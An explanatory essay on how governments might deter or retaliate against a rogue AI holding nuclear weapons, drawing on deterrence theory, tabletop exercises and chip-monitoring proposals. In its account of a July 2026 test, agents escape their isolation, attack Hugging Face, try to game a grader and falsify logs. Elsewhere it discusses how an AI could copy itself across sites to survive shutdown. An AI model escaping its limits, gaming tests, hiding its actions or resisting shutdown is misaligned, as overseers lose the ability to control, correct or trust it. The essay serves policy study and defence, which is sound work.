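# What retaliation against a nuclear-armed rogue AI would target

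## A nuclear attacker with no cities, population or territory

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the potential attacker that it would end up worse off. The theory developed around states and assumes that the attacker has a government, a population and a territory that an enemy can hit. A rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users, would have none of these. If such a system obtained and used a nuclear weapon, the government facing it would have to work out what there was to strike back at.

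There is no public evidence that any AI holds nuclear weapons, and the subject is speculative. The relevant evidence comes from deterrence theory, policy papers, exercises, and records of data centers, power grids and networks failing or being attacked for more ordinary reasons.

### How retaliation deters a state

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, that a state holds back from attacking if it thinks its objectives would take too much to achieve or are too uncertain. It also holds back if it expects penalties that outweigh the benefits. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for instance through missile defenses. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens a penalty afterwards.

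A rough inequality helps to separate the two. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain and q its estimate of the chance that the attack succeeds. Let C be the damage that retaliation would do to it and p the chance that retaliation actually comes. Attacking looks worthwhile only if

q × G > p × C

Denial lowers q, while punishment raises C or makes p more certain. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and leaders do not actually decide by multiplying them. Deterrence also has an unstated condition, which strategists call assurance. The attacker has to believe that it will not be punished if it holds back, because a government that expects to be destroyed either way loses nothing by attacking.

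The obvious way to escape punishment is to destroy the other side's weapons before it can fire them, which would bring p close to zero. Nuclear states spend heavily to prevent this by maintaining a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks. Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in the same interview that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found all but one submarine would still not have won in any meaningful sense. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit secure second strikes with a central role in preventing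 total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

That leaves C, and the question of what the retaliating side should target. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) gives the usual definitions. Counterforce targets are military sites, including but not limited to nuclear ones. Countervalue targets are civilian sites, which in practice has mostly meant cities and industry. For a rogue AI, the counterforce targets that matter are the weapons it holds and the systems that control them.

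American officials have argued over countervalue and counterforce targeting for sixty years. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Congress and the public that deterrence rested on a countervalue threat called "assured destruction". Less openly, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), he also said that the country had more limited options and would not necessarily follow the assured destruction guidelines in a war. Two decades later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the United States did not plan to attack the Soviet population deliberately. *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022) finds the same position in the official reports of 2013 and 2020, which reject the targeting of population centers and commit US plans to the law of armed conflict. Counterforce also has critics,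 including Acton, who in *Optimal Deterrence* traces part of today's danger of escalation, arms racing and proliferation to the American practice of aiming at opponents' nuclear forces.

McNamara's case shows that what a government says it will hit can differ from what it would hit, so declared policy is a limited guide. The dispute matters less here than the premise both camps share, that a hostile state has cities and missiles. Planners therefore have something to target whichever camp is right.

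### Weights, copies and compute

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and fairly ordinary software that reads them. Developers train a model by using large banks of specialised chips to adjust the weights repeatedly until its output is good enough. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The chips and the data centers that house them are usually called compute. An agent is a model that software keeps running on a task, step by step, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

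Anyone with access to the weights file can duplicate it, and the duplicate works exactly as the original does. Here, a copy means one set of the weights, stored or running, that could survive the loss of all the others. A stored copy needs only disk space and does nothing until a person or another program loads it onto suitable chips. A running copy needs those chips, electricity and cooling, plus a network connection to affect anything outside the building. One loaded set of weights can serve many agents at once, so the number of agents is a poor estimate of the number of copies.

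### Which parts of the theory fail

An attacker of this kind has none of the traditional countervalue targets. It has no population to kill, no capital to destroy, and no territory to invade, blockade or seize. Terrorist groups already posed a milder form of this problem for deterrence theory, since many of them also hold no territory, but their members have bodies, money and families.

A rogue AI does depend on compute, which somebody else owns. The chips would most likely sit in commercial data centers that also serve customers unconnected to the attack, in countries whose governments may not know the AI is there. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a preprint by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks how escalatory it would be to attack an adversary's AI infrastructure, and whether AI companies and scientists are legal targets when their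 systems serve a war effort. It is concerned with wars between states and leaves both questions unanswered. A rogue AI makes the position more awkward, because the data centers could be in an allied country or in the retaliating country itself.

The attacker would also be harder to identify. Generous and colleagues note that a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay anonymous, because satellites can detect launches and nuclear forensics can analyze what an explosion leaves behind. These methods identify launch sites and the origins of nuclear material. If the weapon were stolen or hijacked, they would probably lead investigators to the state that built it, which in this situation is another victim.

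Winter-Levy described contests between nuclear powers as a balance of nerves, in which the side willing to run the higher risk of escalation tends to win. Each side limits the risk it will take because it has a country to lose. If one side had no country, the contest would be lopsided, at least in theory. Generous and colleagues go further and argue that deterrence might make no sense against an uncontrolled AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change course, and they argue that such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They make this argument in about a paragraph, without experimental evidence. Whether an AI might act to protect something else, such as its own copies, is an open question.

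Some of the theory still applies. Denial does not depend on what the attacker values, since an attack that cannot succeed is a poor choice for almost any goal. Counterforce also still applies in a way, because nuclear weapons have a physical location whoever or whatever controls them, and an attacker that has fired only some of them has others that a strike might destroy.

### The six-weapon case

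Suppose that a rogue AI controls six nuclear weapons. It detonates one far from any town, makes a demand, and keeps the other five in reserve. Copies of its weights exist at 50 sites in a dozen countries, some running and some only stored.

These numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from any forecast or intelligence estimate, and a case with two weapons and a thousand sites would be just as realistic. But the details affect the government's decision. A detonation at a remote site proves that the AI has working weapons without destroying a city, so the government must decide what to do before the worst has happened. Because the AI has made a demand, the government could give in. And because the AI has five weapons in reserve, a strike could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

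The AI differs most from a state in how well it could survive losing most of its 50 sites. If 49 of its 50 copies were destroyed, it would still have one complete set of weights and could make more copies with enough compute, whereas a country that lost 49 of its 50 largest cities would be finished as a power. The government in the case would also not know at first that there are 50 copies.

The least likely part of the six-weapon case is the AI getting the weapons. The case does not say how this happened, but assumes it did because the question of retaliation only comes up if the AI has them. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue that even a very capable AI would find it hard to interfere with US nuclear weapons, because much of the technology is old and the weapons are not connected to any network. They allow that the systems for transmitting launch orders might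 be easier to hack. They are writing about one country using AI to disable another country's arsenal, not about an AI taking control of weapons and setting one off, and they say the question needs better analysis than theirs.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Many AI agents have already acted together without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the open internet. Many got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

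The fullest outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The first two work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on the weights of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on those of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

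Many of the agents had been given test tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they only wanted to fool the program that graded them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in getting at the grader or learning how it worked. But they had misunderstood it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the grader never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so their effort did nothing for their scores.

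The evidence of unauthorized action is strong. OpenAI describes the events as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its longer technical report calls them an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but mostly went ahead anyway. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. They also found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. This at least raises doubt about how much the loss of any single running agent would count as a punishment.

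The incident is much weaker evidence about anything resembling the six-weapon case. It involved no weapons, the agents were trying to get a passing grade, and neither investigation describes a lasting hostile purpose. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The setting was also unusual. OpenAI says that in a later test, by its own measurement, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The two accounts agree on the main points but are not fully independent.

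The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, used a foothold in a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. None of these companies had decided to attack anyone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

Stopping the agents was comparatively easy once OpenAI knew. It shut down the test runs, deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights. It could do that because it controlled the weights and the machines running them, whereas no single company or government does in the six-weapon case.

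## What the retaliation is meant to achieve

OpenAI only needed its agents to stop, but a government in the six-weapon case could want to punish the AI so that it stops, take away its remaining weapons, disable the AI itself, or show other AIs and other states that such an attack fails. These purposes call for different targets, and a strike that serves one can be useless or harmful for another.

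### Four purposes and their targets

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force gets a result directly, by seizing, disarming or destroying, regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion uses pain, or the threat of it, to make the enemy choose differently. Schelling wrote that force therefore works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while coercion needs a victim that can suffer or has something to lose. He gave the example of two drivers at an intersection, each hoping that the other cares enough about his car or his limbs to give way, and noted that this kind of threat does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

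Punishing the AI would be coercion. The government has to target something the AI would abandon its attack to keep, and leave most of it intact, because the AI would change course only to avoid further damage. An AI counts as wanting to keep something if it gives up other things to keep it, whether or not it has feelings.

The government could disarm the AI by attacking its reserve weapons and the systems that control them, or disable it by attacking its copies and the compute, electricity and networks they run on. Both would be brute force, so their success wouldn't depend on what the AI wants, but the government would have to know where the targets are.

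A government may be able to show others that the attack failed without launching a strike. Those others would be AIs capable of the same thing, and states that might use an AI as cover for an attack of their own. Both would look at whether the attacker got what it demanded and whether it survived. Refusing the demand and restoring services could matter more to them than what the government bombed.

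The same strike can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. Schelling pointed out that a jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while a jail meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds by holding few. Destroying one of the 50 sites in the six-weapon case would do almost nothing to disable the AI, but it might work as punishment if the AI expects to lose more sites. The public would also press for revenge, which Schelling called one of the few satisfactions of war, but revenge offers little help in choosing a target when the attacker has no cities.

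After the AI's first attack, the government can try to deter another and to make the AI hand over its weapons. Schelling called using threats to make an adversary do something "compellence", and explained in *The Art of Commitment* that it is usually harder than deterrence. A threat to drop a large bomb unless the adversary acts is not very convincing, because nobody believes it until the bomb has been released. A deterrent threat can wait until the adversary moves, but compellence often means starting the punishment and continuing until the adversary gives in, so the government must be able to bear the burden for that long.

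Slow pressure suits compellence better. In June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. Schelling reports that the threat worked. The French depended completely on those supplies, and withholding them was not violent enough to provoke a fight. A rogue AI would also depend on supplies, mainly chips and electricity. But it would probably be taking them without their owners' knowledge, so nobody could simply stop the deliveries.

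### Whether an AI has anything to lose

Punishment can fail even if every strike hits its target, because the result depends on how the AI responds. Generous and colleagues expect punishment to fail. They doubt that an uncontrolled AI would weigh penalties as people do, and they argue that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy.

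One argument is that the AI would not care about the penalty, and another is that nobody could impose it. The first is weaker, because Generous and colleagues describe the AI in the same passage as "self-preserving", and a system that works to preserve itself has at least one thing to lose.

The main argument that retaliation could set back an AI with goals, even one that attached no value to its own existence, is that the AI could lose what it needs to reach them. Whatever the goals are, at least one copy of its weights must survive, and it needs compute to run that copy and enough time to finish. Extra copies make it more likely that one survives.

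They would not work equally well as threats, though. Threatening the AI's compute is probably the most useful, because a government could take some away and offer to give it back. A government could also threaten to destroy the last copy of the weights, but doing so would end the bargaining. Destroying only some copies would leave the AI running with fewer backups. Delay would hurt an AI that had a deadline or expected people to build better defenses in the meantime, but would hardly hurt one that could wait.

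It is also unclear at what level a loss would matter to the AI. Schelling noted that the bombing of London in 1940 was pure violence to the people under it, but to Churchill's government it was mostly an inefficiency, since it made people late for work. Losing a data center might be a similar nuisance to an AI that still had 49 others. The Hugging Face agents that sacrificed their own runs are consistent with this, although they had far less at stake.

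Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) give the fullest version of the reply in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. They argue that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, could be deterred much as people and states are, if it understood consequences and people could really destroy it. The decisive target in their account is memory. An AI that loses power can restart from files on a drive, so only erasing or destroying its stored code and data would destroy the AI permanently. They would even leave power, processors and networks available for a while, as bait to reveal where the files are.

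Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan needs a great deal of preparation. Every device would contain separate security hardware that could receive a signal and remove the AI, and governments would have legal authority to destroy devices that lacked this hardware. A government that had prepared none of this before the first detonation could not make the threat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and later the writer Vernor Vinge argued that a machine might act too fast for anyone to switch it off in time. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy dispute this in general but accept it for an AI with access to weapons of mass destruction, which weakens their case against a nuclear-armed AI.

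Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge how little anyone knows about an AI's motives. They cite Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems pursuing almost any objective would tend to protect themselves, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that natural selection gave animals that drive and that AI need not have it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy regard both positions as speculative and assume self-preservation for safety's sake. That assumption is cautious for someone designing an off switch, because it means the AI will resist, but optimistic for someone planning deterrence, because a threat of destruction would not deter an AI that is indifferent to being destroyed.

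The goals also require different levels of secrecy. Disarming or disabling an AI works better if the AI does not expect it. Generous and colleagues worry that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans. But a threat of punishment cannot influence an AI that has never come across it. A government that wanted to keep both options would have to publish the penalty while hiding how it would carry it out.

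### Terrorists who hold no territory

Terrorist groups are the closest human comparison, and strategists have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone can deter them. The Bush administration said in its 2002 security strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, list the three usual reasons given for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" for a retaliatory strike. All three sound like objections to deterring a rogue AI.

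On rationality, they argue that deterrence requires only a group that responds enough to what it stands to gain or lose. Most terrorist groups rank their goals and choose tactics to suit them. An AI able to seize nuclear weapons and make a demand would presumably plan at least that much, which slightly weakens the argument about motive.

Trager and Zagorcheva's answer on willingness to die is more useful. People who will die for a cause still care about it, so a state can threaten the cause. Many groups care most about a local conflict, and a powerful outside state can offer to stay out of it as long as the group does not help more dangerous organizations. They examine this approach in the southern Philippines, where the American and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front on the condition that it not cooperate with al-Qaida. The equivalent for an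 AI would be to threaten whatever it wanted to accomplish. A state would need to know what that was, and the only obvious clue would be the AI's demand, which could be false.

A state can sometimes limit violence that it cannot end. Israel's 1996 bombardment of southern Lebanon did not stop Hezbollah's rockets or make the group abandon its aims. But in an agreement afterwards, Hezbollah committed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies committed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. It lasted about a decade, until Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, within months of the article's publication. By the same logic, a government might get an AI to leave cities alone without getting it to disarm.

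The return address problem is partly practical. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that states do find members of terrorist groups when they devote enough resources, and that they can set back a group's cause without finding anyone, such as by aiding the government it is fighting. They think threats of force are most useful when force can disrupt a group but cannot easily destroy it. A state that could easily destroy the group would just do so, and one that could not hurt it would have nothing to threaten it with. An AI with 50 sites might fall in that middle range.

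Trager and Zagorcheva also describe a case with no solution, in which a fully committed group wants precisely what the state most wants to prevent, so the two have nothing to bargain over. At most the group waits and builds up its strength, which they call temporary deterrence. For the United States, they put only parts of the al-Qaida network in this category. Whether a rogue AI would belong there depends entirely on its goals. One that wanted computing power and freedom from interference might accept a deal, but one whose plans required getting rid of people would not. A quiet period would look the same in both cases, and it would help the government only if the government used the time to find the AI's weapons and copies.

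The comparison with terrorist groups fails in one important way, because an AI can copy itself and needs no recruits. Terrorist groups have members with different levels of commitment, and states can often scare off the less committed, such as financiers. *Deterring Terrorism* relies heavily on this, and *Global Counterterrorism*, a conference paper on the same question, finds opportunities for punishment in a group's need to recruit, train, arm and fund its followers. An AI might still have human helpers who rent it machines or move equipment for it, and ordinary criminal penalties could frighten them.

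The threat of retaliation can also put pressure on states that sponsor terrorists. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a government could escape retaliation by letting a terrorist group deliver its bomb. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a figure of 73 percent for high-casualty attacks in general. They argue that once the group was known, its sponsor would be easy to identify, so a leader who fears retaliation has no reason to use a proxy.

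A rogue AI has no sponsor. If it stole its weapons, the state that built them made no choice that a threat could have changed, although fear of blame might have led it to guard them better. The argument matters more for showing other states that such an attack fails. A government might launch an attack through an AI and then claim to have lost control of it. It would be less tempted to do so if it expected investigators to find out. But Lieber and Press's confidence rests partly on the fact that most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors. An AI would have no such history, so there could be many more suspects.

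### A threat needs an assurance

Even an AI that feared destruction would need a reason to think that complying would save it. Schelling treated this assurance as part of any coercive threat, though it can go unspoken. "The prospect of certain death may stun him," he wrote, "but it gives him no choice." Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy think tank, warns that an unconditional threat may also push an adversary into the act it was meant to prevent.

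To calculate how much this matters, let V be the value to the AI of surviving, and G its expected gain from attacking, after accounting for the chance that the attack fails. Let r be the chance that people destroy the AI after it attacks, and a the chance that they destroy it even if it complies. Destroying it means destroying every working copy, so hidden copies lower both r and a.

If the AI attacks, it can expect G + (1 − r) × V. If it complies, it can expect (1 − a) × V. Complying is better when

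(1 − a) × V > G + (1 − r) × V

and subtracting (1 − r) × V from both sides leaves

(r − a) × V > G

So the AI is deterred only when the extra risk from attacking, multiplied by the value of surviving (V), exceeds the gain (G). The table uses V = 100 and G = 20 throughout. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | r | a | (r − a) × V | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI mostly believes the assurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Yes |
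| The AI mostly doubts the assurance | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| The government hunts copies whatever the AI does | 0.9 | 0.75 | 15 | No |
| Complying means giving up the reserve weapons | 0.6 | 0.7 | −10 | No |

The first two rows have the same threat and differ only in the assurance, and deterrence fails once a reaches 0.4. In the third row the government is much more dangerous to the AI, with a 90 percent chance of destroying it after an attack, but deters it less than in the first row. In the last row the AI is safer keeping its weapons than surrendering them, so it would refuse to disarm even if it gained nothing by attacking. This row also shows why getting the AI to hold its fire should be easier than getting it to disarm, as Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence would suggest.

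The third row is an example of what the political scientist Reid Pauly (2024) calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. Steps that make a threat stronger and more believable also tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. In Trager and Zagorcheva's Cold War example, a state adds nuclear weapons to deter a first strike, but the buildup also gives it more reason to strike first, so the other side may decide to strike before it can.

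Pauly developed the idea from disputes over nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of his later book, reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Those attempts were aimed at human governments, which at least understood what the other side feared and had some experience of its promises. An AI might be easier to coerce in some respects, but nobody has evidence that it would be.

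### Promising to spare an AI that has used a nuclear weapon

Self-interest gives states some reason to keep their assurances to each other. Punishment is a burden on the government carrying it out, so a government that has what it wanted has less reason to continue. With a rogue AI, the government would have a strong reason to continue, because a system that had obtained nuclear weapons once might do it again. If the AI gave up its weapons first, it would have no way to hold the government to its word.

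Other obstacles are political. A leader who promised to spare the AI might lose office to someone who had promised to destroy it. One government could not speak for all the dozen countries where copies were running or stored. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, find that an assurance's credibility depends on the power of the side giving it and on that side's reputation for restraint. No government has had the chance to earn such a reputation with AI systems. An AI could learn from the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI deactivated the model responsible and encrypted its weights.

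Encryption suggests a more modest promise, since whoever holds the key can reverse it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose a similar arrangement, in which cooperative AIs would keep a protected backup in an "ASI Shelter", probably run by a country, and an AI that came out of hiding could move into one. They also suggest pardons for offenses that an AI confesses, and penalties short of destruction for an AI that has shown it can be held accountable. These assurances are uneven. An AI that left out a single offense for which people had evidence could be terminated, which would give an AI with much to confess a reason to stay hidden.

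The AI may also value storage less than freedom. In the calculation above, survival is worth 100 to the AI whether it attacks or complies. Suppose instead that complying means sitting in a locked archive, which the AI values at only 40. With r at 0.6 and a at 0.1, complying is worth 0.9 × 40, or 36, and attacking is worth 20 + 0.4 × 100, or 60. The AI attacks even though it largely believes the promise. Complying becomes the better choice only if storage is worth more than about 67, so the terms of the promise matter as well as its credibility.

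Any promise to spare the AI would also weaken the deterrent effect on other AIs. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that accommodating one group can encourage others to demand the same, and an AI that fired a nuclear weapon and ended up with a protected archive would set that kind of example. But destroying the AI after it had complied would teach the next one that surrender is pointless. A government could reduce the conflict between these aims, but not remove it, by refusing the AI's original demand while keeping its promise to let the AI survive.

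The government would probably be most believable if it promised only not to try to destroy the AI as long as the AI does not fire again. It would have a selfish reason to keep that promise while the AI still held weapons. But the promise would leave five nuclear weapons under the AI's control, which few governments would accept for long, and the AI could work that out.

### One number for the AI's aims

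The condition helps show what deterrence depends on, but it is much less useful as a prediction. It assumes that enough gain from attacking can make up for a lower chance of survival, and the reverse, but an AI might not trade one for the other at all. If it valued survival only as a way to finish a task, and the attack would finish the task, then V, the value it places on survival, would fall to almost nothing once the attack succeeded, as it might for a suicide bomber who expects the cause to benefit.

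The probabilities are the AI's own estimates and could be badly wrong. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to defeat a check that the grader never made. An AI that misread its situation as badly might ignore a serious threat, or attack because of an imaginary one. Deterrence does not require full rationality, as Trager and Zagorcheva stress, but the adversary does have to understand the threat.

A single V also assumes a single decision-maker with stable aims. OpenAI measured a drop in risky behavior under different instructions and software, which suggests that a set of weights does not have one fixed willingness to take risks. In the six-weapon case, copies at different sites could be running under different instructions, so one might accept the government's terms while another fired a weapon. The outcome would depend on the calculation made by whichever copy controlled the weapons, and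 the government might not know which copy that was.

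## Finding the AI and the states it runs in

Before choosing a target, the government in the six-weapon case would need to establish that an AI, and not a state or human group, ordered the detonation. It would also need to know where the AI's copies are, which of them control the five reserve weapons, and who owns and governs each site. Misidentifying the attacker could start a war with an uninvolved country. Missing a few copies could leave the AI running, and misjudging a host government could turn a possible helper into an enemy.

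### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

American officials have rehearsed part of this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour tabletop exercise that the research organization RAND began running in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

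In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told them who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had started taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

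The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

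The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military communications. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. That pressure would be far stronger in the six-weapon case, because the government would know the attacker had five more nuclear weapons.

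Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

The exercise is useful evidence about the questions officials would ask and which of their options conflict, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Everyone played an American, so nobody made decisions for China. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from discussion notes and don't report how many players favored each option. No tabletop exercise can estimate how likely its scenario is, or whether China would help. Robot Insurgency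 also had no nuclear weapons, and the organizers told the players the attacker's identity after a week, whereas a real government would have to work that out and might never be certain.

### Proving that no government gave the order

Nuclear forensics might identify the state that built the weapon, but not who gave the order to fire it. To find that out, investigators would need records from the systems that carried the order and the machines that ran the AI, and those records could be false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI was slow to recognize that its own agents were responsible for that attack.

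RAND's players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them. Investigators could compare a copy's weights with those of known models and perhaps identify the developer. They would still not know whether a person had told the AI to attack, since the same weights will run under anyone's instructions. To find out, they would have to look for payments, accounts and messages that led back to a human organization.

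Finding no trace of human direction would be only weak evidence that the AI acted alone. Suppose the government starts out thinking that a rival state and an AI acting alone are equally likely to be responsible. Suppose also that investigators would find no trace 90 percent of the time if the AI acted alone, and 50 percent of the time if a careful state was behind it. Finding no trace would then raise the probability that the AI acted alone from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 percent. These numbers are invented, but a 36 percent chance that a rival had just used a nuclear weapon would be the main concern in any meeting about what to do next.

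Panda (2026) warns in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that a frightened government deep in a crisis may believe its adversary controls the AI when it lacks firm evidence of who is responsible. The scenario is hypothetical, but players in RAND's game also suspected China before they knew who was responsible.

International law makes that conclusion hard to reach. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that paying, arming and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. That would have required "effective control" of the particular operations. By this standard, a state that built the AI, or that has it running in its data centers, has not attacked anyone unless it directed the attack. Leaders who expected another detonation might not wait for proof that it did.

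### Where the copies run

The methods for finding an AI mostly locate chips rather than the AI itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to locate and monitor the world's AI chips. Their methods include supply chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers.

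Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records can show where large batches went. Electricity suppliers know which sites draw hundreds of megawatts, as the largest data centers do. Cloud companies keep records of who rented which of their machines and when. A government could combine these sources into a reasonably good map of the big sites.

Small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues designed their scheme to prevent the training of dangerous new models, which takes thousands of chips, not to find every machine that could run an existing one. They would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of a trillion learned numbers at one byte each. At full load the servers would draw about 20 kilowatts, about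 as much as 17 average American homes, which would hardly stand out in a factory or an office block. So a site could follow all the proposal's rules and still run a copy of a very capable AI.

A stored copy of the same trillion-number model could be very hard to find. It would fit on one or two ordinary drives, which use no electricity when unplugged, so tracking chips or power would not reveal it.

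Rented and stolen machines pose a different problem. The chips are where the records list them, but the owner may not know what a customer is running, and the customer may be a front company or have had its password stolen. Governments already struggle with remote use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Officials had to address rental separately because a chip can be in one country and its user in another. RAND's players saw a related weakness at home, where the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to report what the AI was doing.

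Even a good search could miss some sites. If it had a 95 percent chance of finding each of the 50 sites, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them would be about 8 percent (0.95^50). For a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the government would need a 99.8 percent chance at each site. In practice the misses would be correlated, because a method that misses one small rented site will probably miss others like it.

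The government would also not know that there were 50 sites to find. It could estimate the total the way biologists count fish in a lake, by searching twice and comparing the results. Suppose chip records lead to 30 sites and network traffic leads to 25, with 15 sites on both lists. The traffic search found half of the sites on the chip list, so it probably found about half of all the sites, which suggests a total of 50. But if both methods mainly detect large sites, the overlap might be 25. The same calculation would then give a total of only 30, and the government would think it had found every site when 20 were still undiscovered.

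Investigators would probably search for the copies that control the reserve weapons by working backward from the weapons, since orders to fire have to reach them. The trail might pass through many machines, and control could move to another copy before investigators reached the end. A copy running on a machine beside the weapons might leave no outside trail. The government could therefore know where most of the AI was running without knowing which copies controlled the weapons at that time.

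### Switching off a site with the host's consent

The government could use emergency powers or a court order to make operators on its own territory disconnect the machines. A cooperating state could do the same on its territory. Nobody would have to use force, and investigators could keep the machines as evidence.

The host could also invite foreign specialists to help, or even agree to a strike. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, an act that would otherwise violate a state's rights is lawful if the state validly consents to it, but only within the limits of that consent. Consent to a team of engineers would therefore not cover a missile strike.

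Shutdown orders would be difficult to time across a dozen host countries because they would have to take effect at nearly the same moment everywhere. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so if one country switched off its sites a day before the next, the AI could replace its losses in between. To coordinate the timing, officials and company staff in every country would have to know beforehand, and any of them might alert the AI by using a network that it was watching.

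Some hosts might refuse even if they believed the evidence. The AI would still have five nuclear weapons, and a country that shut down the computers running it could become its next target. A government asking for help might have to offer protection or compensation, or share intelligence it would rather keep secret.

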